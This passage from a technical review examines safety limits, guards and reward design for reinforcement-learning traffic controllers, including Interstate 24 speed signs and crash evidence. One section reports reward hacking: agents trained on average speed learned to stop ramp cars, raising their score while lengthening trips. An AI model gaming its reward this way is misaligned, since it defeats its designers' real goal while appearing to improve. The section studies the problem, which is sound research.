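- A *shield* is a mask computed from a model of what could happen next. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the risk of every action in every state and blocks those above a threshold. In a small grid world with lava, thresholds of 1% and 0.1% left a few violations, while an agent without a shield kept making them throughout training.

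A traffic shield would need a model of how drivers react, and it could be no more reliable than that model.

### The guards on Interstate 24

The controller on Interstate 24 has three more safeguards, which change a speed limit after the policy has chosen it. The *speed-matching* guard keeps limits close to the actual speed of traffic. If the policy chooses limit $a$, the guard posts

$$V = \begin{cases} \min\big(a_d + 10,\; f(v)\big) & \text{if } a = 30 \\ f(v) & \text{if } a = 70 \text{ and occupancy is high} \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

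where $a_d$ is the limit at the next sign downstream and $f(v)$ is the traffic speed rounded up to a multiple of 10, with the result kept between 30 and 70. If the policy chooses 30 while traffic moves at 44 mph and the next sign shows 50, the sign shows 50. If it chooses 70 on a crowded road where traffic moves at 38 mph, the sign shows 40.

*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the transportation authority wanted speed limits that are easy to explain to drivers, even if this ruled out more unusual ways of dissolving traffic waves. Some of those might have improved both safety and mobility, so this restriction may sacrifice some of each.

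The *maximum-limit* guard lowers any limit that is above the maximum for its stretch of road. That maximum is 70 mph on most of the corridor and 65 or 55 on some parts, and operators can lower it during roadworks. The *debounce* guard lowers a sign's limit when it is higher than the limits on both neighbouring signs. Without it, drivers who passed signs showing 30, 60 and 50 would speed up and then slow down again half a mile later. The 2024 paper replaces the 60 with the lower neighbouring limit, 30, while the later *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* uses the higher, 50, which holds drivers back less.

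The later paper counts how often each guard overrode the policy between March and September 2024.

| Signs | Direction and time | Speed matching | Maximum limit | Debounce | All guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Westbound, all day | 1.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 18.7% |
| All | Westbound, peak | 7.3% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 21.6% |
| All | Eastbound, all day | 2.6% | 9.6% | 0.4% | 12.6% |
| All | Eastbound, peak | 12.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 15.6% |
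| Standard 70 mph maximum | Westbound, all day | 1.3% | 0 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Standard 70 mph maximum | Westbound, peak | 5.2% | 0 | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| Standard 70 mph maximum | Eastbound, all day | 2.1% | 0 | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| Standard 70 mph maximum | Eastbound, peak | 11.7% | 0 | 1.8% | 13.5% |

Most overrides came from the maximum-limit guard and are weak evidence of the policy's quality. All the signs trained with a maximum of 70 mph, so the guard has to correct a sign on a 55 mph stretch whenever the road is clear. On the other signs, the guards acted for about half an hour a day.

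The paper's headline figure is that the policy ran up to 98% of the time, but this includes nights and quiet afternoons, when posting a limit of 70 is easy. In the eastbound peak, when the choice of limit matters most, the guards changed nearly one decision in seven. The figures also count a masked decision as the policy's own, so they don't show how often the mask changed what the policy chose.

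### Limits at traffic signals since SafeLight

*SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tested the same safety rules in different parts of a signal controller. The rules concern permitted left turns, where drivers turn through gaps in oncoming traffic. One rule treats such a turn as unsafe if the 85th-percentile speed of oncoming traffic is above 45 mph. To produce collisions, the study made some simulated drivers ignore vehicles already in the intersection.

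One way to enforce safety rules is to filter the agent's actions, turning the left-turn signal red whenever a rule forbids the turn. Another is to add a penalty for departing from the rules, either to the reward or to the loss function, the error that training minimises. Compared with an agent trained only to reduce waiting, the filter cut collisions at a hypothetical intersection by 94%, and the reward penalty cut them by 99%. The filter still allowed crashes during yellow, such as one between a driver turning left on green and an oncoming driver entering on yellow, because none of its rules covered them.

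With a different learning method, collisions fell from 24.5 per run to 0.2 with the filter and to zero with the reward penalty. Average delay rose by about 55% in both cases but was still 39% lower than with fixed timing. The difference between 0.2 and zero is only two collisions in ten runs, too few to conclude that a penalty is safer than a filter.

Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, used a Lagrange multiplier to enforce limits on how long a light may stay green and how many times in a row a signal may skip a phase or a light. These limits mainly protect drivers from long waits. A separate network learns to predict violations, which gives the multiplier a steadier signal early in training. Satheesh and Powell tested the method in simulations of 12 intersections in Jinan, 16 in Hangzhou and 48 in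 New York.

The method had fewer violations than three earlier methods with a fixed penalty in almost every test, but it didn't eliminate them. On average, its throughput was 4.3% higher and its delay 2.7% lower than with the strongest earlier method, in which each signal learns on its own. When all the limits applied at once, the new method had fewer violations overall than that earlier method, but slightly lower throughput and slightly more delay.

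A multiplier seems the wrong tool for these rules. The controller tracks exactly how long each light has been green and which phases it has skipped, so a mask could enforce most of the limits. Satheesh and Powell suggest making the limits hard constraints in future work.

### What can go wrong with a limit

Choosing $d$ is still a judgement about safety, just as choosing a weight is. But a limit of 8 near misses an hour is easier to discuss than a weight of 1.2, and an agency can start from the rate it sees under its current timing plan. The limit also keeps its meaning when the units of the mobility term change. Stooke and colleagues note that multiplying the reward by ten leaves the best policy the same but makes the right λ ten times larger.

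The multiplier also shows how much extra average delay the limit trades for preventing a near miss. In the example, the relevant value of λ is 1.2, where B and C tie, even though λ keeps cycling between 1.00 and 2.00. At that value, one near miss an hour is worth 1.2 seconds of average delay. With 1,000 vehicles an hour, $20 per vehicle-hour of delay and the earlier assumption of one crash per 10,000 near misses, that values a crash at about $67,000. An agency that finds this too low can tighten the limit.

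Some limits are impossible to meet. With eight phases, even a signal that serves them in strict rotation skips each one six times in a row by Satheesh and Powell's count, so no policy that uses all eight can meet a limit of five. The multiplier λ then keeps rising. If the excess is 1 at every update and $K$ is 0.25, λ reaches 100 after 400 updates, and mobility has less than 1% of the total weight. A steadily rising λ is therefore a sign that the limit may be impossible. Training one agent for safety alone beforehand would give a rough estimate of the strictest achievable limit.

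A mask can have the same problem if it forbids every action. MARVEL's mask never does this because it always allows 30. For self-driving cars, *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* describes a controller that falls back on adaptive cruise control when no safe action remains.

An agent also gains nothing from being safer than the limit requires. Once near misses are well below 8, λ can fall to zero, and the agent will give up any remaining margin for a small gain in mobility. Keeping a modest safety term in the reward alongside the limit avoids this.

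A guard covers only the rules written into it, as the crashes during yellow in SafeLight illustrate. The step-down mask controls what the signs show and has no effect on whether drivers slow down. Guards can also interfere with one another. On Interstate 24, a setting of 60 on one sign allows the sign behind it to show 70. If the maximum-limit guard then lowers the 60 to 55, drivers face a drop of 15 mph. The traffic centre's software checks the limits again before posting them, which should catch such cases. Before the launch, the engineers also ran the controller on live traffic data without letting it change the signs, and revised the guards until they were satisfied with its behaviour.

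## Can the trade-off be chosen after training or taught by comparisons?

An engineer who uses weights or limits usually has to choose them before training and retrain the agent to change them. Some methods instead train for many trade-offs at once, so the engineer can choose one after training. Others replace the weights or limits with comparisons. A person or a language model judges which of two short stretches of traffic is better, and the training program infers a reward from those judgments. Researchers have tried both approaches on traffic signals, though mostly to balance objectives other than safety.

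### A set of policies

The simplest way to postpone the choice is to train a separate policy for each of several weights and test them all. An agency can then compare measured results, like those of A, B and C in the first table, instead of guessing what each weight will do. Its choice also implies how much delay it would accept to avoid a near miss. Ikenaga and Arai (2024), in *Estimating Objective Weights of Pareto-Optimal Policies for Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, study how to find the weights behind a policy.

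Saiki and Arai (2023) trained a set of signal policies for a different reason. Two crossing roads compete for green time, and the best policy depends on the ratio of their traffic flows. The researchers trained a policy for each ratio and switched policies as the ratio changed. In simulation, average travel times were shorter than under rule-based control or a single-objective agent, whether the ratio stayed constant or varied. *Coordinated Traffic-Signal Control of Wide Area Network via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Saiki and Arai, 2025) extended the method to a network by adding a higher level of control above the individual intersections.

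The controller can select a policy by itself based on the ratio of flows, which detectors can measure. But a person would have to choose between policies that trade safety against mobility, because no detector can measure how much delay a city should accept for fewer near misses.

The usual way to train many policies, evolving a large population of them, can also require an impractical amount of interaction with the environment, as Zhao, Che and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

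### One policy that takes the weight as an input

A cheaper alternative is to train one policy that receives the weight along with the traffic state. Adam and Schmidtner (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, did this for bus priority, where holding a green for a bus delays other traffic. An operator sets a bus weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The delay of all vehicles, buses included, gets the remaining $1-w$. Their method, Envelope Q-learning, works as follows:

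1. The agent observes the traffic and receives a value of $w$, which the program draws at random during training.
2. For each phase, a neural network estimates two returns, one for bus delay and one for the delay of all vehicles.
3. The agent multiplies the two estimates by their weights, adds them and requests the phase with the highest total. Early in training it tries a random phase 10% of the time, and later 2%.
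4. The program stores what happened, keeping the two rewards separate, so it can reuse the same experience with other weights. It draws 16 weights for each update.
5. The program corrects the estimates, using the rewards just received and the network's estimates for the next state.

Suppose a bus is approaching on a side street while the main road has a green. The numbers here are invented.

| Action | Bus return | All-vehicle return | Total at *w* = 0.3 | Total at *w* = 0.7 |
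|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the main road green | −30 | −100 | **−79** | −51 |
| Switch to the side street | −10 | −130 | −94 | **−46** |

The same network keeps the green at a weight of 0.3 and switches at 0.7. Suppose the agent switches and, over the next 4 seconds, receives rewards of −2 for buses and −12 for all vehicles. For the next state, the network's best estimates are (−9, −125) when its input is 0.7 and (−6, −130) when its input is 0.9. At a weight of 0.7, these pairs are worth −43.8 and −43.2, so the program uses the second, even though it comes from an input of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.975, the new target for switching is −2 − 0.975 × 6 = −7.85 for buses and −12 − 0.975 × 130 = −138.75 for all vehicles. Training then moves the network's estimates for switching, −10 and −130, part of the way towards these targets. Good behaviour that the agent learns at one weight therefore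 improves its estimates at others.

The weight $w$ is harder to interpret than it looks because bus delay counts in both terms. A second of bus delay always has a total weight of 1, while a second of car delay has a weight of $1-w$. A bus therefore counts as much as 2 cars at $w=0.5$, 3.3 at 0.7 and 10 at 0.9. At 1, cars don't count at all. The reward also penalises very long waits for other vehicles, but this penalty is part of the all-vehicle term, so it shrinks as $w$ rises and disappears at 1. A similar control for safety and mobility would need to keep its basic protections outside the weighted terms.

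Adam and Schmidtner trained a separate policy for each of 13 simulated intersections and tested each policy at 11 settings. The table gives average delays in seconds at two of those settings.

| Intersection | Control | Buses | Other vehicles | Worst-delayed tenth of other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Fixed timing | 23.2 | 23.2 | 68.9 |
| New York | *w* = 0.3 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 57.9 |
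| New York | *w* = 0.5 | 14.0 | 10.9 | 60.1 |
| New York | *w* = 0.7 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 61.5 |
| Chicago | Fixed timing | 93.7 | 92.0 | 295.0 |
| Chicago | *w* = 0.3 | 36.4 | 57.4 | 165.0 |
| Chicago | *w* = 0.5 | 30.7 | 58.3 | 173.7 |
| Chicago | *w* = 0.7 | 32.9 | 65.3 | 198.0 |

In New York, the weight works as intended. In Chicago, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 delayed other vehicles more without helping buses. On average, about 8 of Chicago's 11 settings were worse on both measures than some other setting, so an agency would have to test every setting before letting operators use it.

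Training a separate agent for each of the 11 weights took 5.5 million decisions per intersection, compared with 500,000 for the single policy. At the three intersections where Adam and Schmidtner compared them, the single policy covered the range of trade-offs about as well as the separate agents. However, the separate agents used a different learning method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing one network.

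At 8 of the 10 remaining intersections, the policy beat fixed timing for both buses and other vehicles at most settings. It did worst at another Chicago intersection, where it beat fixed timing for both at only 1 of 11 settings, even though the method had been tuned there. Results tended to be worse at signals with more phases. Adam and Schmidtner advise operators to keep to moderate weights, save high ones for exceptional situations and return to a lower weight if other traffic suffers too much. They also acknowledge that their weighted sum may miss compromises where the front curves inward.

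In *SIGMA*, Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) let operators give emergency instructions in everyday language. A language model converts each instruction into a list of priorities, and a separate signal controller acts on them. In simulations of four intersections in Kolkata, waits and queues were shorter than with fixed, actuated or ordinary learned control. The objectives include fairness and priority for emergency vehicles, but not avoiding near misses.

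### Learning a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning asks people to choose between alternatives instead of setting numbers. An annotator compares two segments of traffic, each one or more decisions long, and the program fits a reward to the answers. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)/\beta}}$$

This is the probability that the annotator prefers segment 1. $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of the fitted rewards over each segment, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the preference more certain for a given difference between the sums. If the sums are 2.5 and 1.0 and $\beta$ is 1, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or 82%. The fitting error is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the actual answer. It is 0.20 if the annotator chose segment 1 and 1.70 if they chose segment 2, so the unexpected answer causes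 a larger correction. After thousands of comparisons, the fitted reward can score traffic that nobody has compared, and the agent trains on those scores.

Comparisons between segments of the same length can't determine whether a constant should be added to the reward for every step. Adding 5 per step raises $R_1$ and $R_2$ equally, so the new reward fits the answers just as well as the old one. As with the reward hurdle, the constant matters only if runs can differ in length, for example because a crash ends one early.

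Annotators may also judge the decision itself, not just its immediate result. Someone who considers only the next few seconds will prefer a segment without a phase change, but someone who thinks ahead may prefer a segment with one. The formula assumes that annotators consider only the next few seconds. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to bring people's answers closer to what such a formula assumes.

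### A language model as the judge

Zhao and colleagues had a language model compare traffic at their simulated four-way intersection. An engineer describes the goal in words, which in the main experiment was to reduce carbon emissions with little or no loss of throughput. After every 5,000 decisions, the program draws 5,120 random pairs of segments of simulated traffic and keeps the 1,024 for which the predictions of three reward networks differ most. It turns each segment into a text that lists the current phase, the density and queue in each lane, the vehicles served and the carbon emitted. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, compares each pair and answers 1, 2 or 0, where 0 means no difference or an uncertain comparison. The program discards the pairs marked 0, refits the reward networks and recalculates the rewards of all stored decisions.

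The agent learned more slowly at first than agents with fixed rewards, probably because its reward kept changing. After about 40,000 decisions, it did better than agents trained for throughput alone or emissions alone. An agent trained on the best weighted sum of the two still did slightly better, with similar throughput but emissions of about 60 grams per second, compared with 65.

Zhao and colleagues set the weights in that weighted sum by trying nine values for the throughput weight, from 0.1 to 0.9, and choosing 0.7 after comparing throughput, emissions, speeds and queues. Because the two terms have different units, one more vehicle per step at that weight offsets only 2.3 more grams per second of emissions. A finer search might have found a better weight.

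The comparisons replaced those nine training runs with one run and about 20,000 labels, which reportedly cost $0.10 to $0.20 in total. That cost implies 50 to 100 tokens (pieces of words) per label, which seems too few for two descriptions of traffic, but even ten times the cost would be only $1 to $2.

About 44% of the labels were zeros. If most of these were assigned to pairs in which one segment had better throughput and the other had lower emissions, the program discarded the comparisons that were most informative about the trade-off. The published results don't show whether this happened. A stronger language model might leave fewer pairs undecided.

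In a second experiment, the objectives were throughput in the north-south and east-west directions, with equal demand in both. When the instruction was to balance them, throughput was almost equal. The north-south share rose to 58% when the instruction was to prioritise that direction because of buses, and to 77% when it was to ensure high throughput there because of possible emergency vehicles.

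The wording clearly affected the policy, but the size of the effect would have been hard to predict. Demand was 1,400 vehicles an hour in each direction. North-south vehicles made up 77% of those that got through, so even if all 1,400 got through each hour, only about 420 east-west vehicles could have. At least 70% of east-west demand therefore went unserved, which few engineers would accept just in case an ambulance comes.

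The study had no safety objective, and the descriptions contained no information for judging near misses. The engineer asked for at most a marginal loss of throughput but left the definition of marginal to the language model, so the model's trade-off between throughput and emissions is hidden. An engineer could estimate it by presenting pairs that differ only in those two measures and finding where the model's answer changes.

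People can also provide the judgements. For *BEVLight* (2026), they ranked every feasible phase at each decision to help the controller learn to score them. Ranking four phases gives six pairwise comparisons, while picking only the best gives three. In one example, people ranked a phase that would serve no vehicles below one that would serve some, a difference that would have been lost if they had picked only the best phase.

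### Adding safety to the comparisons

*C2T* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a language model compare descriptions that cover safety (time to collision, harsh braking and the risk of red-light running) as well as queues and delay. The program fits a reward to the model's answers and adds it to an ordinary traffic reward. If time to collision is too low, braking is too hard or there is a risk of red-light running, a hand-written rule removes the fitted reward and applies a penalty.

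In simulations of Jinan, Hangzhou and New York, average travel time was 7 to 10% shorter than under the baseline controllers. In Jinan and Hangzhou, times to collision were also longer and harsh braking was less frequent. Removing the hand-written rule shortened travel times slightly but made both safety measures noticeably worse. Much of the safety benefit therefore seems to have come from the rule, which uses two of the quantities that Chen and colleagues used to measure safety.

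In this design, a penalty of 1 would have nearly the same effect as a penalty of 100. According to the paper's formulas, the program multiplies each part of the reward by its weight and then divides the result by its standard deviation, which cancels the weight. Chen and colleagues say separate instructions for safety and efficiency are possible in principle, but they tested only one fitted reward.

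### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the reward formula. *Exploring the Roles of Large Language Models in Reshaping Transportation Systems* (2025) describes earlier work that used ChatGPT to help design policies for traffic with both robot and human drivers. In *Large language model-enhanced reinforcement learning for generic bus holding control strategies*, a language model writes a reward for deciding how long buses should wait at stops, then revises it based on the results. The program filters out rewards that don't work. The tests varied the number of bus lines, the number of stops and passenger demand.

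In *MAESTRO* (Wu, 2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote reward code for traffic signals at 16 simulated intersections in Hangzhou. MAESTRO checked that the code ran and produced values within bounds, then mixed its output with an ordinary reward. The average return was about 1% higher than with the ordinary reward alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The main text reports four training runs, but only two finished, according to the appendix. An agent trained with the ordinary reward and a different sequence of scenarios did better than the one trained with the generated rewards.

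Wu also reports large reductions in delay, but they come from a single run, and the average travel times exceed 700 seconds in simulations reported to last 360. At least one of those figures must be wrong. The study doesn't measure traffic safety, and its "safety check" applies to the code. *MAESTRO* therefore provides little evidence that generated rewards improve signal control. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) found that the average generated reward fails, so it takes many attempts to find a good one.

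### Who should choose?

Engineers make part of the choice when they decide whose delay to measure. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) counts 11 studies whose reward is only queue length, a measure that gives a full bus the same weight as a car with one occupant and usually leaves out pedestrians. It also describes a reward based on the number of delayed travellers, including those on buses and on foot.

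Even a moderate setting can involve such a judgement. Under Adam and Schmidtner's formula, weights from 0.3 to 0.7 count a bus as 1.4 to 3.3 cars. Counting a bus with 30 passengers as 30 cars with one occupant each would require a weight of about 0.97, which is in the range they would reserve for exceptions. They have good technical reasons for this advice, but the agency and the public should decide whether a bus passenger counts as much as a driver.

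Asking road users to compare segments would give them a say, but pooling their answers can leave a minority without influence. Suppose 70% prefer a faster segment and 30% a safer one. With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the faster segment a reward that is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher. An agent choosing between those two outcomes would then pick the faster one every time, as if everyone had preferred it. If pedestrians make up most of the 30%, the preferences of the people most at risk don't affect the agent's choice.

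It might be better for engineers to train and test a range of policies and for the agency to choose among them after consulting road users, including pedestrians. Operators could still adjust bus priority during the day, because detectors quickly show when other traffic is being delayed. But ordinary detectors wouldn't warn operators who traded safety for speed, because they don't count near misses.

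## Does a high reward mean safer and faster traffic on the road?

A high reward means that an agent scored well on its designer's formula in its designer's simulator. Crashes on the road may not change, because the formula only uses a proxy for them, and trips can get longer if the agent raises its score in a way nobody intended. Crash records are available for Interstate 24, where a policy trained on a published reward has controlled the new signs. The records suggest that the signs prevented some crashes, but the estimates range from almost none to about a quarter, and none of them separates the effect of the learned policy from that of the rules that ran before it.

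### From near misses to crashes

A simulated safety score based on near misses is a good guide to safety on the road only if fewer near misses reliably mean fewer crashes. Gettman, Pu and colleagues examined that link for the Federal Highway Administration in 2008 by simulating 83 signalised intersections and comparing the number of near misses, or conflicts, with crash records from the real intersections. Intersections with more simulated conflicts tended to have more crashes, but the conflicts explained only about 41% of the variation in crashes, while a model based on traffic volume explained 68%.

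The link between near misses and crashes may be even weaker when an agent is trained to reduce near misses. Busy intersections have more of both, so part of the correlation comes from traffic volume. A signal agent can't reduce the number of cars that arrive, so it has to reduce near misses at the same volume. Comparing intersections doesn't show how that affects crashes.

Simulated drivers are also too careful. At each step, a typical simulator calculates a speed at which the driver could still stop behind the car ahead, so drivers don't look at their phones or misjudge gaps unless a programmer adds such errors. The SafeLight study had to add some to get any collisions. The safety score then depends partly on the researchers' guesses about how people err.

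Real crashes often begin with an error of this kind. *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025) describes two crashes on the morning of 31 January 2024. At 5:45, a driver changed lanes improperly and crashed. No queue had formed, so the speed-limit signs were not yet warning drivers. The signs upstream then came on, but there was still a rear-end crash in the queue at 6:20. A simulator would produce neither crash if its drivers never changed lanes carelessly and always braked in time.

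*Sim2Signal* tests a related problem, in which the agent's reward omits something the agent is later scored on. Signal agents train on their usual reward, then run in a second simulator that scores them on a hidden objective. That objective can include carbon emissions and near misses, which the first simulator can't compute. The agents did worse than one trained directly on the hidden objective. The researchers found no existing remedy for this gap, so they built three. One estimates the hidden objective's weights from the total scores of test runs and retrains the agent. The other two try many weights on the terms that the first simulator can compute, and either can produce a worse controller than the original agent. Reweighting delay and queue length can't make up for a missing safety term unless one of them tracks near misses.

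### Raising the average speed by stopping cars

An agent can also exploit a reward by earning a high score in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an early traffic example. An agent controlled robot cars that had to merge from a ramp into a highway full of simulated human drivers. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small neural networks let the cars merge. Agents with larger networks learned to stop a car on the ramp so that it wouldn't slow the many cars on the highway.

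A made-up example shows why this increases the reward. Suppose 18 cars are on the highway, two are on the ramp, and every trip is 1.5 km long.

| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars stop for most of 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 18 highway cars | 15 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Speed of the two ramp cars | 15 m/s | 0 |
| Average speed | 15 m/s | 18 m/s |
| Trip time, highway cars | 100 s | 75 s |
| Trip time, ramp cars | 100 s | 600 s |
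| Average trip time | 100 s | 127.5 s |

Average speed rises by 20% while the average trip takes 27.5% longer. The momentum reward that Mundane and colleagues proposed for traffic signals is also an average speed when all vehicles have the same mass. A signal agent could therefore raise it by leaving two cars at a red light on a side street.

Pan and colleagues call the abrupt change in behaviour between smaller and larger networks a phase transition. Engineers may miss it, because testing a weak agent may reveal no problem, and when a stronger agent starts to exploit the reward, the learning curve shows only improvement. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine flawed rewards, not all of them for traffic, and sorted the flaws into three types. A designer may give the right objectives the wrong weights, measure the wrong quantity (speed instead of commute time, as here), or measure the right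 quantity in too small an area. The third flaw is a risk with MARVEL's local rewards.

Checking the reward against ordinary traffic would not have caught the problem on the ramp. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan found that average speed and commute time are correlated when people drive normally, but that an agent trained to maximise average speed did worse on the designers' true goal than typical human drivers. They define reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true goal under some ordinary policy, when this makes the true result worse than under that policy. By the same reasoning, near misses may predict crashes well in everyday traffic but stop doing so once an agent has learned to avoid whatever the simulator counts as a near miss.

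Their remedy is to penalise the agent for straying far from the situations the ordinary policy produces, where the correlation is known to hold. This also rules out some unusual policies that might be better. The speed-matching guard on Interstate 24 has a similar effect.

Later researchers also use the merging task. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a fleet of robot cars rewarded for average speed blocks the ramp completely, and the researchers try to correct such rewards with feedback. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a max-min method, which prepares the agent for the worst case, on a version of the task whose true goal is short commutes and gentle acceleration. None of these versions makes avoiding crashes the true goal, so they show how a mobility term can fail but show little about safety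 terms.

The speed-limit signs on Interstate 24 can't hold cars on a ramp, so this exploit isn't possible there for now. However, Tennessee is designing ramp signals for the corridor, and a signal rewarded only for speed on the main road could hold cars on the ramp, as the robot cars did.

### Warnings from the learned policy

The speed-limit signs on Interstate 24 came on in June 2023 and at first followed hand-written rules. The learned policy took over on 8 March 2024, with 67 controllers (34 westbound towards Nashville and 33 eastbound) on 17 miles of highway. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* compares the learned policy with the latest version of the rules.

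The main test was whether drivers got a warning before they reached slow traffic. If a driver falls below 30 mph between two signs, the first sign should have shown 30 when the driver passed it. A warning is false if a sign shows 30 and the driver then stays above 40 mph until the next sign. The researchers calculated the paths of virtual cars from speeds cameras recorded along about four miles of road on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. The learned policy set the signs, and the rules ran in the background on the same radar data.

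| Algorithm | Data it received | Data used to judge it | Slow traffic with a correct warning | Warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned policy | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Learned policy | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned policy | Cameras, average of all lanes | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned policy | Cameras, each lane separately | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

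The learned policy missed 11.4% of the cases in which it should have warned drivers, compared with 25.6% for the rule-based algorithm, without raising more false alarms. This is the best field evidence in its favour, because both algorithms were compared on the same traffic on the same days. However, the measure favours the learned policy, because its reward penalised any limit other than 30 in congestion.

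The way success was measured affected the results almost as much as the choice of algorithm. The learned policy appeared to miss only 2% of cases when judged by the same radar data it used to choose limits. The cameras recorded more than five times as many misses, because averaging radar readings over 90 seconds hides short slowdowns. Giving the policy camera data would have removed nearly half of the remaining misses without changing its reward.

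The learned policy also reacted faster to unexpected congestion, such as the queue behind a crash. Zhang and colleagues marked 546 such events by hand between 1 January and 20 June 2024. On average, the learned policy lowered a speed limit less than a minute after the congestion began, while the rules took 2.15 minutes, a difference the paper reports as a 75% reduction. The traffic management centre's own reports, which covered 337 of the events, came more than nine minutes after the congestion began, and some of the staff now check the cameras when the signs change unexpectedly. The learned policy ran only in the background until 8 March, so for part of this comparison it had no influence on drivers.

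Better warnings prevent crashes only if drivers respond to them. Gu and Han estimated compliance by comparing posted limits with average speeds in each lane from September 2023 to April 2024. Compliance was highest in the slow lane and lowest in the fast lane, and lower among morning commuters heading into Nashville than among those going home. But the limits are meant to match the speed of traffic, so average speeds close to the limit don't show that drivers slowed down because of a sign.

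### Did crashes fall by 26%, 14% or 7%?

The March 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues reports a preliminary 26% fall in the crash rate. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (July 2026) reports a 14% fall while the signs were active and a 7% fall in primary crashes, which are crashes that did not result from an earlier one. The 7% figure comes from the state's own evaluation, *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025).

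| Crashes counted | Periods compared | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active, per month | One year before and one year after 20 June 2023 | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive, per month | Same | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together, per month | Same | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Primary crashes, per year | January 2021 to 19 June 2023, and 20 June 2023 to December 2024 | 1,811 | 1,679 | −7% |
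| Rear-end crashes, per year | Same | 770 | 697 | −10% |
| Serious-injury crashes, per year | Same | 31 | 33 | +6% |
| Fatal crashes, per year | Same | 9 | 8 | −11% |

"Active" means that the nearest sign showed less than its maximum limit. On a clear road, the signs show the maximum and give no warning, so Zhang and colleagues treat crashes at those times as a rough comparison group. They don't explain how they got 26%, but a 14% fall and a 12% rise are 26 percentage points apart. The more usual calculation, dividing one change by the other, gives a relative fall of about 24%.

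Total crashes in the same data didn't fall. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the signs may have prevented crashes in slow traffic while heavier traffic caused more elsewhere. Alternatively, some crashes may have been counted in the wrong row. Because the signs didn't exist before the launch, the researchers ran the algorithm on old radar data to estimate when they would have been active. Gu and Han found the old radar data too limited to describe traffic before the launch and used another source. If the reconstruction marked signs as active slightly too often, fewer than three misplaced crashes a month would account for the whole pattern.

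The difference between 18.4 and 15.8 crashes a month could also be due to chance. Over a year, those rates come to about 221 and 190 crashes. If crashes occurred independently, two equally dangerous years would differ by at least that much about one time in eight. The contrast between active and inactive signs is less likely to be due to chance, but it depends on correctly classifying each crash by whether the signs were active.

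These monthly counts also include less than a third as many crashes as the state's. Zhang and colleagues counted only crashes that appeared in the traffic centre's log and could be matched to unexpected congestion in the radar data. They could easily have missed a minor collision in the usual morning queue.

Crash records are incomplete. Over about five months, the traffic centre's database contained only 56% of the crashes that cameras detected on their stretch of the road, and the database of police reports contained 45%. More than a third appeared in neither. The share of crashes that the traffic centre logged also rose by 7% after the launch, so its records could hide part of a fall in crashes.

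### Nearby highways as a comparison

Other highways near Nashville give some idea of what would have happened without the signs. Castro and Barbour compared the year starting in July 2023 with the annual average for the previous two and a half years. Total crashes fell by 2% on Interstate 24 but rose by 13% on parts of Interstates 65 and 40. If crashes on Interstate 24 would also have risen by 13% without the project, it prevented about 270 crashes a year.

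The comparison is useful because all three roads shared the same regional growth, but the conclusion depends on that assumption. Castro and Barbour value the prevented crashes at $29.8 million a year, which accounts for most of the project's estimated return of about $5 for every dollar spent. About 44% of that value comes from preventing one fatal crash a year. Fatal crashes on Interstate 24 had fallen from 8.8 to 8 a year, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

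Gu and Han, at the University of Tennessee, used a statistical model and a group of similar roads to predict how many crashes would have happened on Interstate 24 without the signs. Rear-end crashes were 14.0% below the prediction, sideswipe crashes 3.2% and crashes with only property damage 3.8%. Total crashes, summed across the severity categories, were about 6% below the prediction, much less than the 15-point gap in the state's comparison. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of comparison roads, period and model. Gu and Han describe the safety improvement as statistically significant, but their table of estimates for the signs has no margins of error.

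Some of their most widely repeated figures are unreliable. The table lists 34 crashes with suspected serious injuries after the launch, against a predicted 29.32, which would be an increase. Yet it reports a fall of 18.1%, which fits only if the 34 should be 24. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026) then presents 18.1% as the fall in all crashes, not just those with suspected serious injuries.

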